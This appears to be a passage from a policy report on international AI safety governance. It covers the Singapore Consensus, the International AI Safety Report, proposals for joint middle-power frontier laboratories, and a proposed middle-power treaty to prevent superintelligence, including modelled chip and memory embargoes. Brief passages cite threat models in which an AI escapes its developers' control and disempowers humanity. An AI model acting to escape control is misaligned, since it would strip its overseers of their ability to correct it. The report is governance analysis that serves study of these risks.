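No government has made the Hiroshima reports compulsory. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) notes that filers emphasised EU legislation when they explained what had shaped their governance, so the reports may reflect regulation rather than influence it. The Hiroshima principles may have more influence in Japan, where companies take official guidelines seriously and the guidelines for businesses refer advanced developers to the principles.

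### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore was trying to connect a different pair of rivals. On 26 April 2025 its government gathered more than 100 people from eleven countries to discuss research on AI safety. Thousands of researchers were already in the city for ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, which made the meeting cheaper to arrange and easier to attend without political controversy.

The American participants included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, MIT and Stanford. The Chinese participants included people from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Staff from several countries' safety institutes also took part. They all attended as experts, so nobody had to commit a government or a company to anything.

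*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published on 8 May 2025, began as a draft by a planning committee whose members included Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The committee based the draft on the first International AI Safety Report and other recent lists of research priorities. Participants commented on the draft, and the committee kept the points that had broad support. There was no vote, and no government signed the final document.

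The document divides the research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** means measuring how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes making tests precise enough to repeat and helping outside auditors to check the results.
- **Development** means building systems that are trustworthy from the start. Researchers have to specify how a system should behave, design it to behave that way and verify that it does.
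- **Control** means watching a system after release and intervening when something goes wrong. It also covers monitoring AI across the wider economy and helping society to withstand failures.

This structure let the participants avoid their governments' main disputes. An American and a Chinese scientist can agree that nobody knows how to measure deception reliably while disagreeing about export controls, open weights and who should regulate AI. But the list is so broad that a laboratory could probably describe almost any safety project it already had as one of the priorities. The list also includes no funding commitments.

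The terms are also used in China. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the Consensus as a reference point for evaluation, regulation and cooperation. The organisation is based in China, and the report's contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the model developer MiniMax. But Xue and Zhang contributed to both documents, so this is partly self-citation. The report came out in November 2026 and cites the May 2025 text, which suggests that Singapore had not produced a newer edition.

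It is hard to identify a change in practice that the Consensus caused. Singapore's joint tests with other safety institutes began earlier and had their own organisers. The Consensus has not led to a binding rule, but Singapore was not asking for one.

### Which subjects rivals can share

Scientists were a sensible group to start with because they already worked together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers. Official talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments have been much rarer.

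The paper, co-written by Bengio, describes four ways cooperation on safety could backfire. Cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to sabotage or misuse something. The researchers then consider four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | What rivals could share | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check a claim, such as how much computing a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or a partner hides a flaw that lets it cheat |
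| Protocols | A common definition of an incident, or standards for protecting weights | Countries and companies push for rules that favour them |
| Infrastructure | Testing software, or a joint computing cluster | A partner tampers with the cluster or uses it to build something harmful |
| Evaluations | Tests for bias, false statements or performance in different languages | Tests for hacking or weapons reveal secrets, or show a rival how to get more out of its models |

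Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the easier subjects. Verification usually confirms what a developer has already disclosed. A rival would learn little about building a better model from a method for checking how much computing a laboratory says it used. Protocols mostly consist of what all sides already know. Two governments can agree on how soon a company should report an incident without discussing any particular company's weaknesses.

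Evaluations are harder to share safely because a good tester has to bring out the most a model can do, and the techniques for doing that can also improve models. The paper's example is the instruction to "think step by step", which began as a simple way to get better answers from language models and is now built into some of them. A detailed test of whether a model can help make biological weapons also gives anyone who wants such a model a score to aim for.

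The Cold War offers some precedent for sharing selectively. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The locks made accidental war less likely, and American officials could explain them without revealing how the weapons worked. Under the later Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

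The paper is an assessment by specialists who did not try to measure the benefits of cooperating on each subject, and the easiest subjects may be the least urgent. For example, a method for verifying how much computing a country uses is of little use until two countries have agreed on a limit, and Washington and Beijing have not. Still, the analysis explains a good deal about the go-betweens' choices. The Hiroshima code is a protocol, and the Singapore Consensus lists evaluation as a research problem but does not call for anyone to share tests for bioweapons.

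A go-between might eventually also make some evaluations easier to share. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure environments that keep test data private. If Singapore ran one, an American institute could have a Chinese model tested without giving the test questions to the model's developer. Both sides would have to trust Singapore's computers and staff, which would be difficult for tests related to weapons.

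### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 agreed to support a shared review of the science of advanced AI, chaired by Bengio. Britain provides the staff who run it. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio's team also published two short updates in late 2025 because the field was moving too fast for an annual report.

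The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. Governments and international bodies each nominate a representative to an advisory panel, which comments on the scope and the drafts. Its members can object, but Yoshua Bengio and the writers decide what the report includes.

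At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio's arrangement is much faster and prevents any single government from weakening a finding, but a government can more easily ignore a text it has not approved.

The International AI Safety Report is not allowed to recommend policies. It can explain that a safeguard often fails, that evidence about a risk is growing or that experts disagree, but it cannot tell a government to require tests, set a threshold or pause development. This restriction probably made it possible to include nominees from both the United States and China, which would not have accepted the same recommendations.

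According to *Time* magazine, the United States declined to back the second edition of the International AI Safety Report after backing the first. American researchers still contributed, so scientific cooperation was less affected than official cooperation. The United Nations has since set up its own scientific panel, which published a preliminary report in July 2026. The UN panel has a stronger claim to represent poorer countries, but governments can now cite whichever of the two reviews suits them.

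The International AI Safety Report has done the most to build a shared vocabulary. The World Internet Conference's report relies on it repeatedly, including for evidence that frontier models can help attackers find software vulnerabilities and write malicious code. The Chinese scientist Zeng Yi, who co-led the conference's report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, had earlier represented China on Bengio's advisory panel. As in Singapore, the same few people carry ideas from one place to another. They can do so when official relations are poor, but only as long as they remain welcome in both countries.

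The report's closest connection to binding rules is also a person, Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which covers many of the same risks as the report. The report can't be credited with the rules, though, because EU legislators had agreed on the AI Act before even the interim edition appeared.

### How far convening leads to action

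The best support for Turobov's argument may be the AI Act's definition of an "AI system", which the EU based closely on the OECD's. Wording from a voluntary forum now helps determine which products fall under European law. But the OECD could not have enforced the definition itself. It became binding only because the EU had the power to legislate and a market that companies wanted to enter.

The World Internet Conference's report also compares 24 countries' readiness to deal with frontier AI, using public information up to August 2026. It rates 14 as having fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms and sharing standards or testing methods. Only seven had such arrangements for warning other countries about risks and holding joint exercises, and only six for reporting incidents and near misses. The ratings suggest that countries find it easier to join international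 discussions than to build what those discussions recommend, but they rest on judgement and cannot show what caused the difference.

In June 2026, policy specialists met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the second International AI Safety Report, and many of them wanted middle powers to set guardrails together. One adviser said "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, and saw this as a reason to build a coalition with more leverage. Another participant had heard from employees of American AI companies who distrusted their own government and hoped that middle powers would act.

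Governments that lack that leverage can still use what the go-betweens have produced. Japan or Canada could add a Hiroshima report to the evidence it asks for when it buys AI. Cohere would have little extra work because it has already written one, and Mistral would have a commercial reason to file the one it promised.

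## Building models together under one safety policy

Governments can set safety rules more easily for a model they own than for one they buy. Several proposals would have middle powers pool money, computing capacity and staff to train advanced models together. The main aim is independence from American and Chinese suppliers, but the partners could also write rules on testing, security and release into the project's founding contract.

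Countries can save money by training an AI model together, because training costs the same however many people later use the model, while the cost of running it grows with use. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI website, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Ten countries could split the cost of training one model, and each could then pay to run it as much as it needs.

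### How access could enforce the rules

Suppose Canada, Germany and Japan founded a joint laboratory. Before training began, they would sign a contract listing the dangerous abilities to test for, the results that would stop a release, and who would run the tests. The three countries' safety institutes would be a sensible choice, because their staff would not profit from a release. Every site that held the model's weights would have to meet the same security standard. A partner that removed the safeguards or released an untested version would lose access to the model.

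Losing access to the shared model is a real penalty, which the Seoul commitments lacked. Restricting access also discourages free riding, since outsiders don't get the model. But the penalty works fully only if the model runs on servers the project controls, because a country with its own copy of the weights can break the rules and keep using the model.

Unfortunately, countries would join such a project largely because they fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off, so many will want their own copy of the model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) would guarantee members access and let the founders decide whether to license the model, run it centrally or publish it. A workable compromise might be to let members hold copies but give the next model only to those that have kept the rules. Models become outdated quickly, so withholding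 the next one would still hurt members that broke the rules.

Training a model across several countries makes it harder to secure. Abecassis and colleagues point to French and British work on federated learning, in which each computing centre trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Sensitive data can then stay in the country. But every participating centre normally receives the model's weights, so a thief could steal them by breaking into any one centre.

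### What the proposals contain

The *Blueprint*, written by Bengio and 28 others, is addressed to "AI bridge powers", its term for countries that have good researchers, data and computing but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. *Building CERN for AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a European-led laboratory. *CERN for AI*, an earlier report the organisation published as the International Center for Future Generations, gives a budget. ECFR and Brookings made their proposals in 2026.

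| Proposal | Members | Money | Who decides | Safety terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | "Bridge powers", not listed | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure | Appointed managers, overseen by member states | A general commitment to responsible development |
| Centre for Future Generations | EU and EEA countries, with partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada | €30–35 billion over three years, in the earlier report | Member countries, advised by two expert boards | Trustworthy AI as the core mission; tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology |
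| ECFR | The EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea | The EU's €20 billion for gigafactories, with other members paying for access | Not specified | Left for later |
| Brookings | Europe, Japan and South Korea first | Several hundred billion dollars over several years | A supermajority for major allocations; professionals for technical matters | Shared testing; members may not undermine the coalition's security |

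Abecassis and colleagues, ECFR and Brookings do not name a test result that would block a release. The Centre for Future Generations comes closer by proposing a board that would check whether the work still fits the laboratory's mission, but member countries would keep final control.

Brookings proposes the most useful mechanism, which it calls "contribution-for-access". Countries and companies that supply money, technology, energy, data or purchase commitments receive matching rights to the shared infrastructure and intellectual property, and keep those rights only while they keep contributing. The partners could also make access conditional on complying with a safety policy. Brookings also wants governments to commit part of their purchasing to the coalition's products. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so a safety test attached to even a small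 share of that would matter to suppliers.

The coalition that Brookings proposes would need a safety policy that also covers models its partners did not build. The coalition would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and similar systems, and would adapt American or Chinese open-weight models where that is cheap and secure. The partners could not control how DeepSeek trained a model, but they could decide which tests it must pass before it is used to run a power station.

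Requiring a supermajority of the partners to release a model is safer than requiring one to block a release, because it lets a worried minority stop the release. However, a country could also use this rule to hold up a model for commercial reasons.

ECFR thinks that building first and leaving governance for later would suit Japan, which has an innovation-focused AI law, and India, which regulates lightly. Doing so would probably attract more members. But a country that already has the model has little reason to accept new conditions, so the founders would do better to agree on at least testing and security at the start.

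### What the money would buy

Spending €30–35 billion over three years comes to at most €12 billion a year, less than 2% of the $700 billion that five American companies expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because those companies also build data centres to serve customers worldwide. A joint project could leave that cost to its members and pay only for research and training.

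Abecassis and colleagues estimate training and computing cluster costs from past trends. They start with about $480 million for training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 and multiply by 2.4 each year, which gives $6.6 billion for a leading training run in 2028. For the cluster, they start with $3 billion and multiply by 1.9 each year, which gives $20.6 billion. On these figures, €35 billion would pay for one leading cluster and perhaps two or three large training runs.

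The estimate may well be too low. It leaves out salaries, and a frontier laboratory also needs many experiments and failed attempts. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that other forecasts are much higher. Their method gives $1.15 billion for a training run in 2026, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected runs of $5–10 billion by then. Brookings acknowledges that its figure of several hundred billion dollars far exceeds the tens of billions that European and national programmes could plausibly provide.

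Supporters reply that clever research can replace some of the spending. Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which spent less than the leaders and came fairly close to them. Mistral is a weak example now that its best model scores less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra. Abecassis and colleagues also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people born in Europe or India who have spent their careers in California, and it is unclear how many would move back. Bengio is more hopeful. He told The Logic that it would be a "huge mistake" to conclude that middle powers are too late to catch up.

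### What companies and governments have agreed

The biggest merger so far among developers behind the frontier is between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) reported for Reuters that Cohere agreed in April 2026 to buy Aleph Alpha for an undisclosed price. Sifted's *Aleph Alpha strikes $20bn merger deal with Canada’s Cohere* (2026) valued the combined group at around $20 billion. Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, promised Cohere €500 million. The two developers signed a definitive agreement in September, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026).

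A full merger goes further than any of the proposals, because one company needs only one safety policy. *Sovereign AI for the World* (Schwarz Digits, 2026), the companies' announcement, promises pooled engineers and computing, control over customers' data and "responsible innovation", but contains no rules on testing or release. The merged company will probably use Cohere's framework, which has no fixed threshold for catastrophic risk.

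Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has since argued for a stricter standard. At the ALL IN conference in Montreal in September, he proposed that developers define risks on measurable scales, prove a system safe before deploying it and report failures publicly, Mondaq reported. He also accused some companies of using talk of extinction to justify rules that hurt their competitors. Cohere would have to do more than its current check for regressions to meet the standard Gomez proposed.

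Canada and Germany also promised up to C$150 million and €100 million respectively to LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that Bengio founded in Montreal. LawZero is trying to build AI that understands and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. This is the clearest case of two middle powers paying jointly for safety, though the research idea may fail. The funding also gives both governments a chance to set conditions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes Canada as having given up comprehensive AI legislation in favour of domestic capacity, targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues. A funding agreement is therefore one of the few ways its government can bind a developer.

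The European Future AI Initiative is the closest thing to the joint laboratory in the proposals. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched it on 2 December 2026. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* describes it as a non-profit laboratory owned by a consortium of the participating states. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. That is €160 million a year, less than half of what Grok 4 cost to train. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

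The seven governments are also considering giving the laboratory 100 million hours of processor time a year, or about 11,400 chips running constantly. If the chips were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and ran at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations a year, fourteen times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The laboratory may never train a model that large, because it plans to divide the time among projects, many of them on simulation and models of the physical world. But its founders have not yet settled the licences for its models and weights, so they have not decided whether anyone will be able to download them.

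Mistral has mostly chosen industrial partners. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, led a $2 billion investment in the company in 2025 (Goldman, *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*, 2026). Mistral and ASML now plan to develop computing capacity together as part of an alliance of eight European companies (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). One of the alliance's projects mentions safety, but in reference to simulations for cars. In November 2026, Mistral and Cohere agreed to some independent testing of their models in a separate declaration (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

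### What Airbus and CERN pooled

Supporters of joint development often cite Airbus. French and German manufacturers founded it in 1970, and Spanish and British companies later became partners. Each built part of the aircraft in its own factories, and the wings came from Britain. Governments lent much of the development money and recovered it from sales. The partners stayed because none of them could challenge Boeing alone, and a factory that made only wings was worth little without the rest of the plane. Even after the British government withdrew from the project in 1969, the British manufacturer Hawker Siddeley kept making the wings.

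Brookings draws a lesson from how Airbus and Gaia-X, a European cloud project, were organised. Airbus was responsible for delivering a product and had customers with binding orders, whereas Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no product for which anyone was responsible. The comparison with Airbus is weaker on whether partners would stay. A trained model cannot be divided among partners as an aircraft can be divided into wings and fuselage, so a partner with a copy of the weights can leave and still have a working model. Partners would stay to get the next model, or because each controlled something the others needed, such as chips, electricity or data.

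Airbus is also a useful precedent on safety, because aviation authorities, rather than the company, decided whether its planes were safe to fly. In 1970 European authorities began writing common certification codes for large aircraft, partly because companies from several countries were building planes together. A joint AI laboratory could create the same demand for common rules, and its founders could let an outside body decide whether to release its models.

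CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, pooled its accelerators and staff in one place. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, and its members fund its annual budget of about 1.3 billion Swiss francs roughly in proportion to national income. Most members have stayed because they could not afford such machines alone, although Spain left in 1969 and did not return until 1983. Stefania Bonaldi, head of innovation for Italy's Democratic Party, said in Il Riformista's *CERN per l'IA* that the party supports a "CERN for AI" costing €700 million to €1 billion a year. That is less than CERN's budget and far too little to compete at the frontier of AI.

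CERN's founding convention requires the laboratory to make its results public and do no work for military purposes. Partners can evidently write such rules into an agreement and keep to them for seventy years. But a publication requirement is wrong for a dangerous model, whose weights should sometimes stay secret. CERN's rules are also easier to keep when the results have little immediate military or commercial value, whereas Abecassis and colleagues count stronger military capabilities among the benefits of their project.

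CERN and Mistral are building a model called Flare that will learn from simulated particle collisions, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. They can probably share it safely for the same reason CERN can publish its physics research.

### Whether another laboratory would make AI safer

The main objection to a joint frontier project is that it adds a competitor. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that concentrating frontier development in one international institution could make that development easier to secure, particularly if each additional developer brings large risks. A middle-power project would have the opposite effect, because OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep developing their own models. There would be one more set of weights to steal, and more people would know how to build a dangerous model. The leaders might also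 hurry to stay ahead.

Other governments could feel threatened too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that states may fear that a country with a national AI project will use the results against them. A project with ten owners might look less aggressive, but its military benefits would still worry countries outside it.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that a responsible project would attract scarce researchers, so other laboratories would have to behave better to keep them, in what they call a "race-to-the-top". They add that a public project would not need to pursue short-term profit and could spend more on trustworthiness. Anthropic has long justified its own existence with a similar argument, and its record supports both sides. Other developers published safety frameworks after Anthropic published its first in 2023, but Anthropic also became one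 of the strongest competitors in the race.

Abecassis and colleagues urge governments to act quickly and say that only frontier-competitive capabilities would free members from dependence, so supporters cannot easily argue that the project would be too weak to be dangerous. Abecassis and colleagues also consider it an advantage that members with different interests would find it hard to withhold the technology. That would help poorer countries get access, but it would be a serious weakness if tests showed that a model should not be released.

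A single global project would not add a competitor if it replaced the existing ones. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that members could keep imposing restrictions on such a project, but that it would need perhaps unprecedented coordination and could become powerful compared with any one of them. More modestly, countries could cooperate on what they already supply. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, gives the example of French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies that make different parts of the light-based components for AI chips. This kind of cooperation adds no frontier developer, but it also gives the partners no shared model to attach safety rules to.

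The objection applies less to LawZero, which is looking for a safer design rather than trying to match GPT-6 Astra. But LawZero wants its AI to be capable as well as safe. If it succeeds, Canada and Germany will have to decide who may have the weights, which would be easier to agree on now than once the model is valuable.

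## The proposed treaty among middle powers against superintelligence

In 2025 two London organisations proposed that middle powers should stop everyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligent AI. They were Conjecture, an AI company, and ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban. Treaty members would give up the most dangerous AI research themselves and use trade, sanctions and, as a last resort, force against any country that continued it.

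### What the treaty would prevent, and why

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far beyond human ability, but definitions differ. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) requires that advantage only in virtually all economically relevant fields. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* adds that such systems would act on their own and could overpower a country's security services. Inspectors could not measure any of these traits before the system existed, so a treaty has to restrict an earlier step, such as very large training runs.

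Conjecture and ControlAI rely on a companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025). It argues that once AI does most AI research, whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow until it has overwhelming power over every other country, a "decisive strategic advantage". The paper predicts that the superpowers will therefore race, with one of three outcomes: one of them dominates the world permanently; one loses control of its AI and humanity dies out or is permanently disempowered; or a rival that sees itself losing attacks first and starts a major war.

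A middle power comes out well only if a superpower wins without a war, keeps control of its AI and then respects the sovereignty of countries that can no longer resist it. If each of these had an independent 70% chance, all three would happen about 34% of the time.

The claim that a lead can only grow is probably the weakest step in the argument. Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the American leaders, partly by learning from published work, and a thief who copies a model's weights can close a gap very quickly. Companies might publish less and guard their weights better once AI does their research, but this is uncertain. The case for a treaty doesn't depend entirely on this claim, because a close race is as dangerous as a lopsided one if nobody can control superintelligence.

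### How the penalties would tighten

The agreement would start by having members impose comprehensive export controls on AI-related hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. Conjecture and ControlAI cite trade clauses in the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents.

Heavier penalties would depend on what a country outside the treaty did. Members would agree in advance on red lines for AI research and on a response to crossing each one. As a country crossed more serious lines, members would move from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes, and finally to complete economic isolation.

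All members would impose each penalty at the same time, so an outsider would know what to expect. Acting together is also meant to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition, but this is doubtful because Washington could concentrate its tariffs on one member, such as the Netherlands.

In the most extreme clause, members would recognise egregiously dangerous AI research as an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack, which would let them claim a right to use force in self-defence. The UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far it covers attacks that have not happened yet. Members could not expect the Security Council to settle the question in their favour, because the United States and China both have a veto.

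Threats of this kind are more believable from a superpower. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers will use cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centres and power supplies, to stop a rival's superintelligence project. China could plausibly carry out such attacks against the United States. Canada and South Korea could not do so without risking their own survival, and both depend on the American military for defence.

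### Who would have to join

The agreement would take effect only once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then, governments could sign and see who else was willing without provoking a superpower or bearing the economic cost of an embargo too small to work.

The population condition is much harder to meet than the output condition. The EU and Britain together produce about a fifth of world output at market exchange rates, so they could nearly meet the output condition alone. But the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada have only about 9% of the world's people. Adding India would take them well past 20%. Without India, they would need something like Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil, Mexico and at least one more country. The population condition would make the coalition more legitimate, but it would also give a near-veto to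 India, which regulates AI lightly.

Neither condition measures leverage over AI. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan hold most of the vital positions in the chip supply chain outside the United States, but they account for only about 7% of the world's output and less than 3% of its population. A coalition could therefore meet both conditions without several of the countries that could slow AI development. Taiwan may be unable to sign, since most governments do not recognise it as a state.

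Conjecture and ControlAI expect the coalition to grow because each new member increases the disadvantages of staying outside. They argue that eventually either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and neither would want to be the one left isolated. The strategy works best while leaders still doubt that superintelligence is close. They concede that a government expecting total victory within a few years might accept even complete isolation temporarily.

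### Inspection, and a draft that starts with the superpowers

The middle-power agreement is meant to pressure countries to join an inspection system, but it leaves the design of that system to others. For that design, Conjecture and ControlAI suggest using the relevant articles of a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned about superintelligence.

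The draft by Scher and colleagues would control AI training through the chips it needs. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing AI chips using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Members would track new chips from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Scher and colleagues argue that this is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that come from a few suppliers.

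Inspecting a country that has refused to join is much harder. The coalition would have to judge from outside whether an American company had crossed a red line, and many of its members rely on American intelligence. Satellites can detect a new data centre but not research on automating AI development. Penalties tied to chips or construction would therefore be easier to apply fairly than penalties tied to research.

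Unlike Conjecture's and ControlAI's proposals, MIRI's draft starts with the United States and China leading the coalition. They are the first members of an Executive Council that decides unanimously. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the council appoints the head of a technical body that tracks chips and, in an emergency, can change the training limits for up to thirty days without the council's approval. Other states with significant power or leverage over AI could join the council later.

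| | Conjecture and ControlAI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts | Middle powers with 20% of world output and population | The United States and China |
| Main source of pressure | Members' trade with outsiders | The two superpowers' influence over everyone else |
| Limits on AI | Red lines on dangerous research | A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring from 10^22 |
| Last resort | Claims of self-defence | Narrow cyber or military operations against facilities |

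The training limits would severely restrict developers behind the frontier. MIRI's upper limit is a tenth of the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Training DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal. By the usual estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the limit after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens, far fewer than developers normally use. Mistral and Cohere could keep selling their existing models but couldn't train successors at anywhere near the present scale. Their governments would initially have no vote on the council.

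MIRI has a good reason for including middle powers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. That developer could well be in France or South Korea.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) also argues against relying on penalties, on the grounds that too many powerful people believe they can win the race and grow immensely rich, so no threat will deter them. Governments would instead have to make superintelligence impossible to build. The middle-power plan partly does this, because withholding chips works even on a government that doesn't fear sanctions, though only until that government finds another supplier.

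A superpower might also change its mind out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to show that a moratorium can benefit a superpower that expects losing control of AI to be harmful enough. Middle powers could then achieve more with evidence about that danger than with sanctions. Each side would still need to check that the other was complying, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats states' willingness to accept this monitoring as a key issue.

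### What middle powers could withhold

Middle powers have five main kinds of leverage over AI development. The timings below are rough judgements, since no government has tried an embargo like this.

| What they could withhold | Main holders | When it would bite | How a superpower could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | The Netherlands, Japan and Germany | Over several years; within months if repairs stopped too | Withhold American parts and software |
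| Materials | Japan, for wafers and light-sensitive coatings | Weeks to months, depending on stocks | Find new suppliers; restrict other minerals |
| Memory chips | South Korea | A few months | Tariffs; doubts about military protection |
| Data-centre sites | The UAE, Malaysia, Norway and others | Immediately, but only for computing in that country | Stop chip deliveries and build elsewhere |
| Market access | The EU, Japan, Britain and India | Immediately for sales, slowly for research | Tariffs; cutting off AI and cloud services |

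ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the most advanced chips. It sold 44 of them in 2024 for about €8.3 billion. A ban on new machines would barely affect this year's chip production, because factories would keep using the machines they have. Refusing repairs and spare parts would reduce production much sooner. But ASML makes the machines' light sources in San Diego, so the American government could stop ASML from building machines for anyone.

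An equipment embargo would hurt China less than the United States, because China has already lost much of this trade. ASML has never delivered an extreme-ultraviolet machine there, and since December 2024 American rules have also restricted sales of the memory used in AI chips. Chinese companies have had years to start on substitutes. A new embargo would mostly hurt American developers, at least at first, and the US government would probably see it as helping China.

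In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tried withholding materials from South Korea by tightening export controls on three chemicals used to make chips and displays. Korean manufacturers found other suppliers, developed some substitutes at home and avoided serious stoppages. Korean consumers boycotted Japanese beer and clothing, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Similarly, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the superpowers could replace foreign parts of the AI supply chain in "a handful of years".

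This makes an embargo a risky use of a country's position. Small Wars Journal (2026) counts economic indispensability among the ways a middle power can resist coercion, along with military strength and partnerships. Indispensability protects a country only while others need what it sells, and an embargo gives them a strong reason to find alternatives.

Retaliation can also be fast. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory within days, carmakers were soon short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. That dispute concerned one company and fairly cheap components, whereas fully isolating China's economy would put nearly every industry in the coalition at risk.

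Data-centre hosts have less leverage, because most supercomputing capacity is already in the United States and China. Members have more leverage through access to their markets, but restricting it would mean losing the best AI systems. A German hospital, for example, might have to replace GPT-6 Astra with Mistral Large 4, a noticeably weaker system.

Smaller demands would be easier to meet and more credible. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr to make access to members' combined markets depend on testing before release and independent audits. OpenAI could meet those terms and keep its European customers, but a demand to abandon superintelligence would require it to give up its central goal.

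### A memory embargo in figures

Memory is probably the best case for an embargo. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, put Micron's share at about 21% in mid-2025, leaving roughly 79% for the two Korean companies.

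Suppose American developers have 10 million AI chips and plan to add another 10 million over the next year. South Korea then stops all deliveries, and Micron's memory is enough for only 21% of the planned chips. The developers get 2.1 million new chips and end the year with 12.1 million instead of 20 million. That is about 40% fewer than planned, but still more computing power than they had when the embargo began.

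If Micron doubles its output every year, it supplies enough memory for 4.2 million chips in the second year and 8.4 million in the third. The developers then reach 20 million chips after about two years and five months instead of one year, so the embargo delays them by about seventeen months.

The real delay could be shorter if Micron diverted memory from phones or other countries' orders, or if developers used other types of memory or got more out of their existing chips with better algorithms. It could be longer if Japan and Taiwan joined the embargo, because Micron makes much of its advanced memory there. Seventeen months could be very valuable if governments used them to negotiate inspections. Otherwise, the United States would end up with a memory industry that South Korea could no longer threaten.

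South Korea would bear most of the burden. It exported about $173 billion of semiconductors in 2025, roughly a quarter of its total exports. AI memory is only part of that, but American tariffs could also hit its other chips, cars and ships. About 28,500 American troops are also stationed in South Korea to help deter the North. Other members could promise money for lost sales, but they couldn't easily replace the troops.

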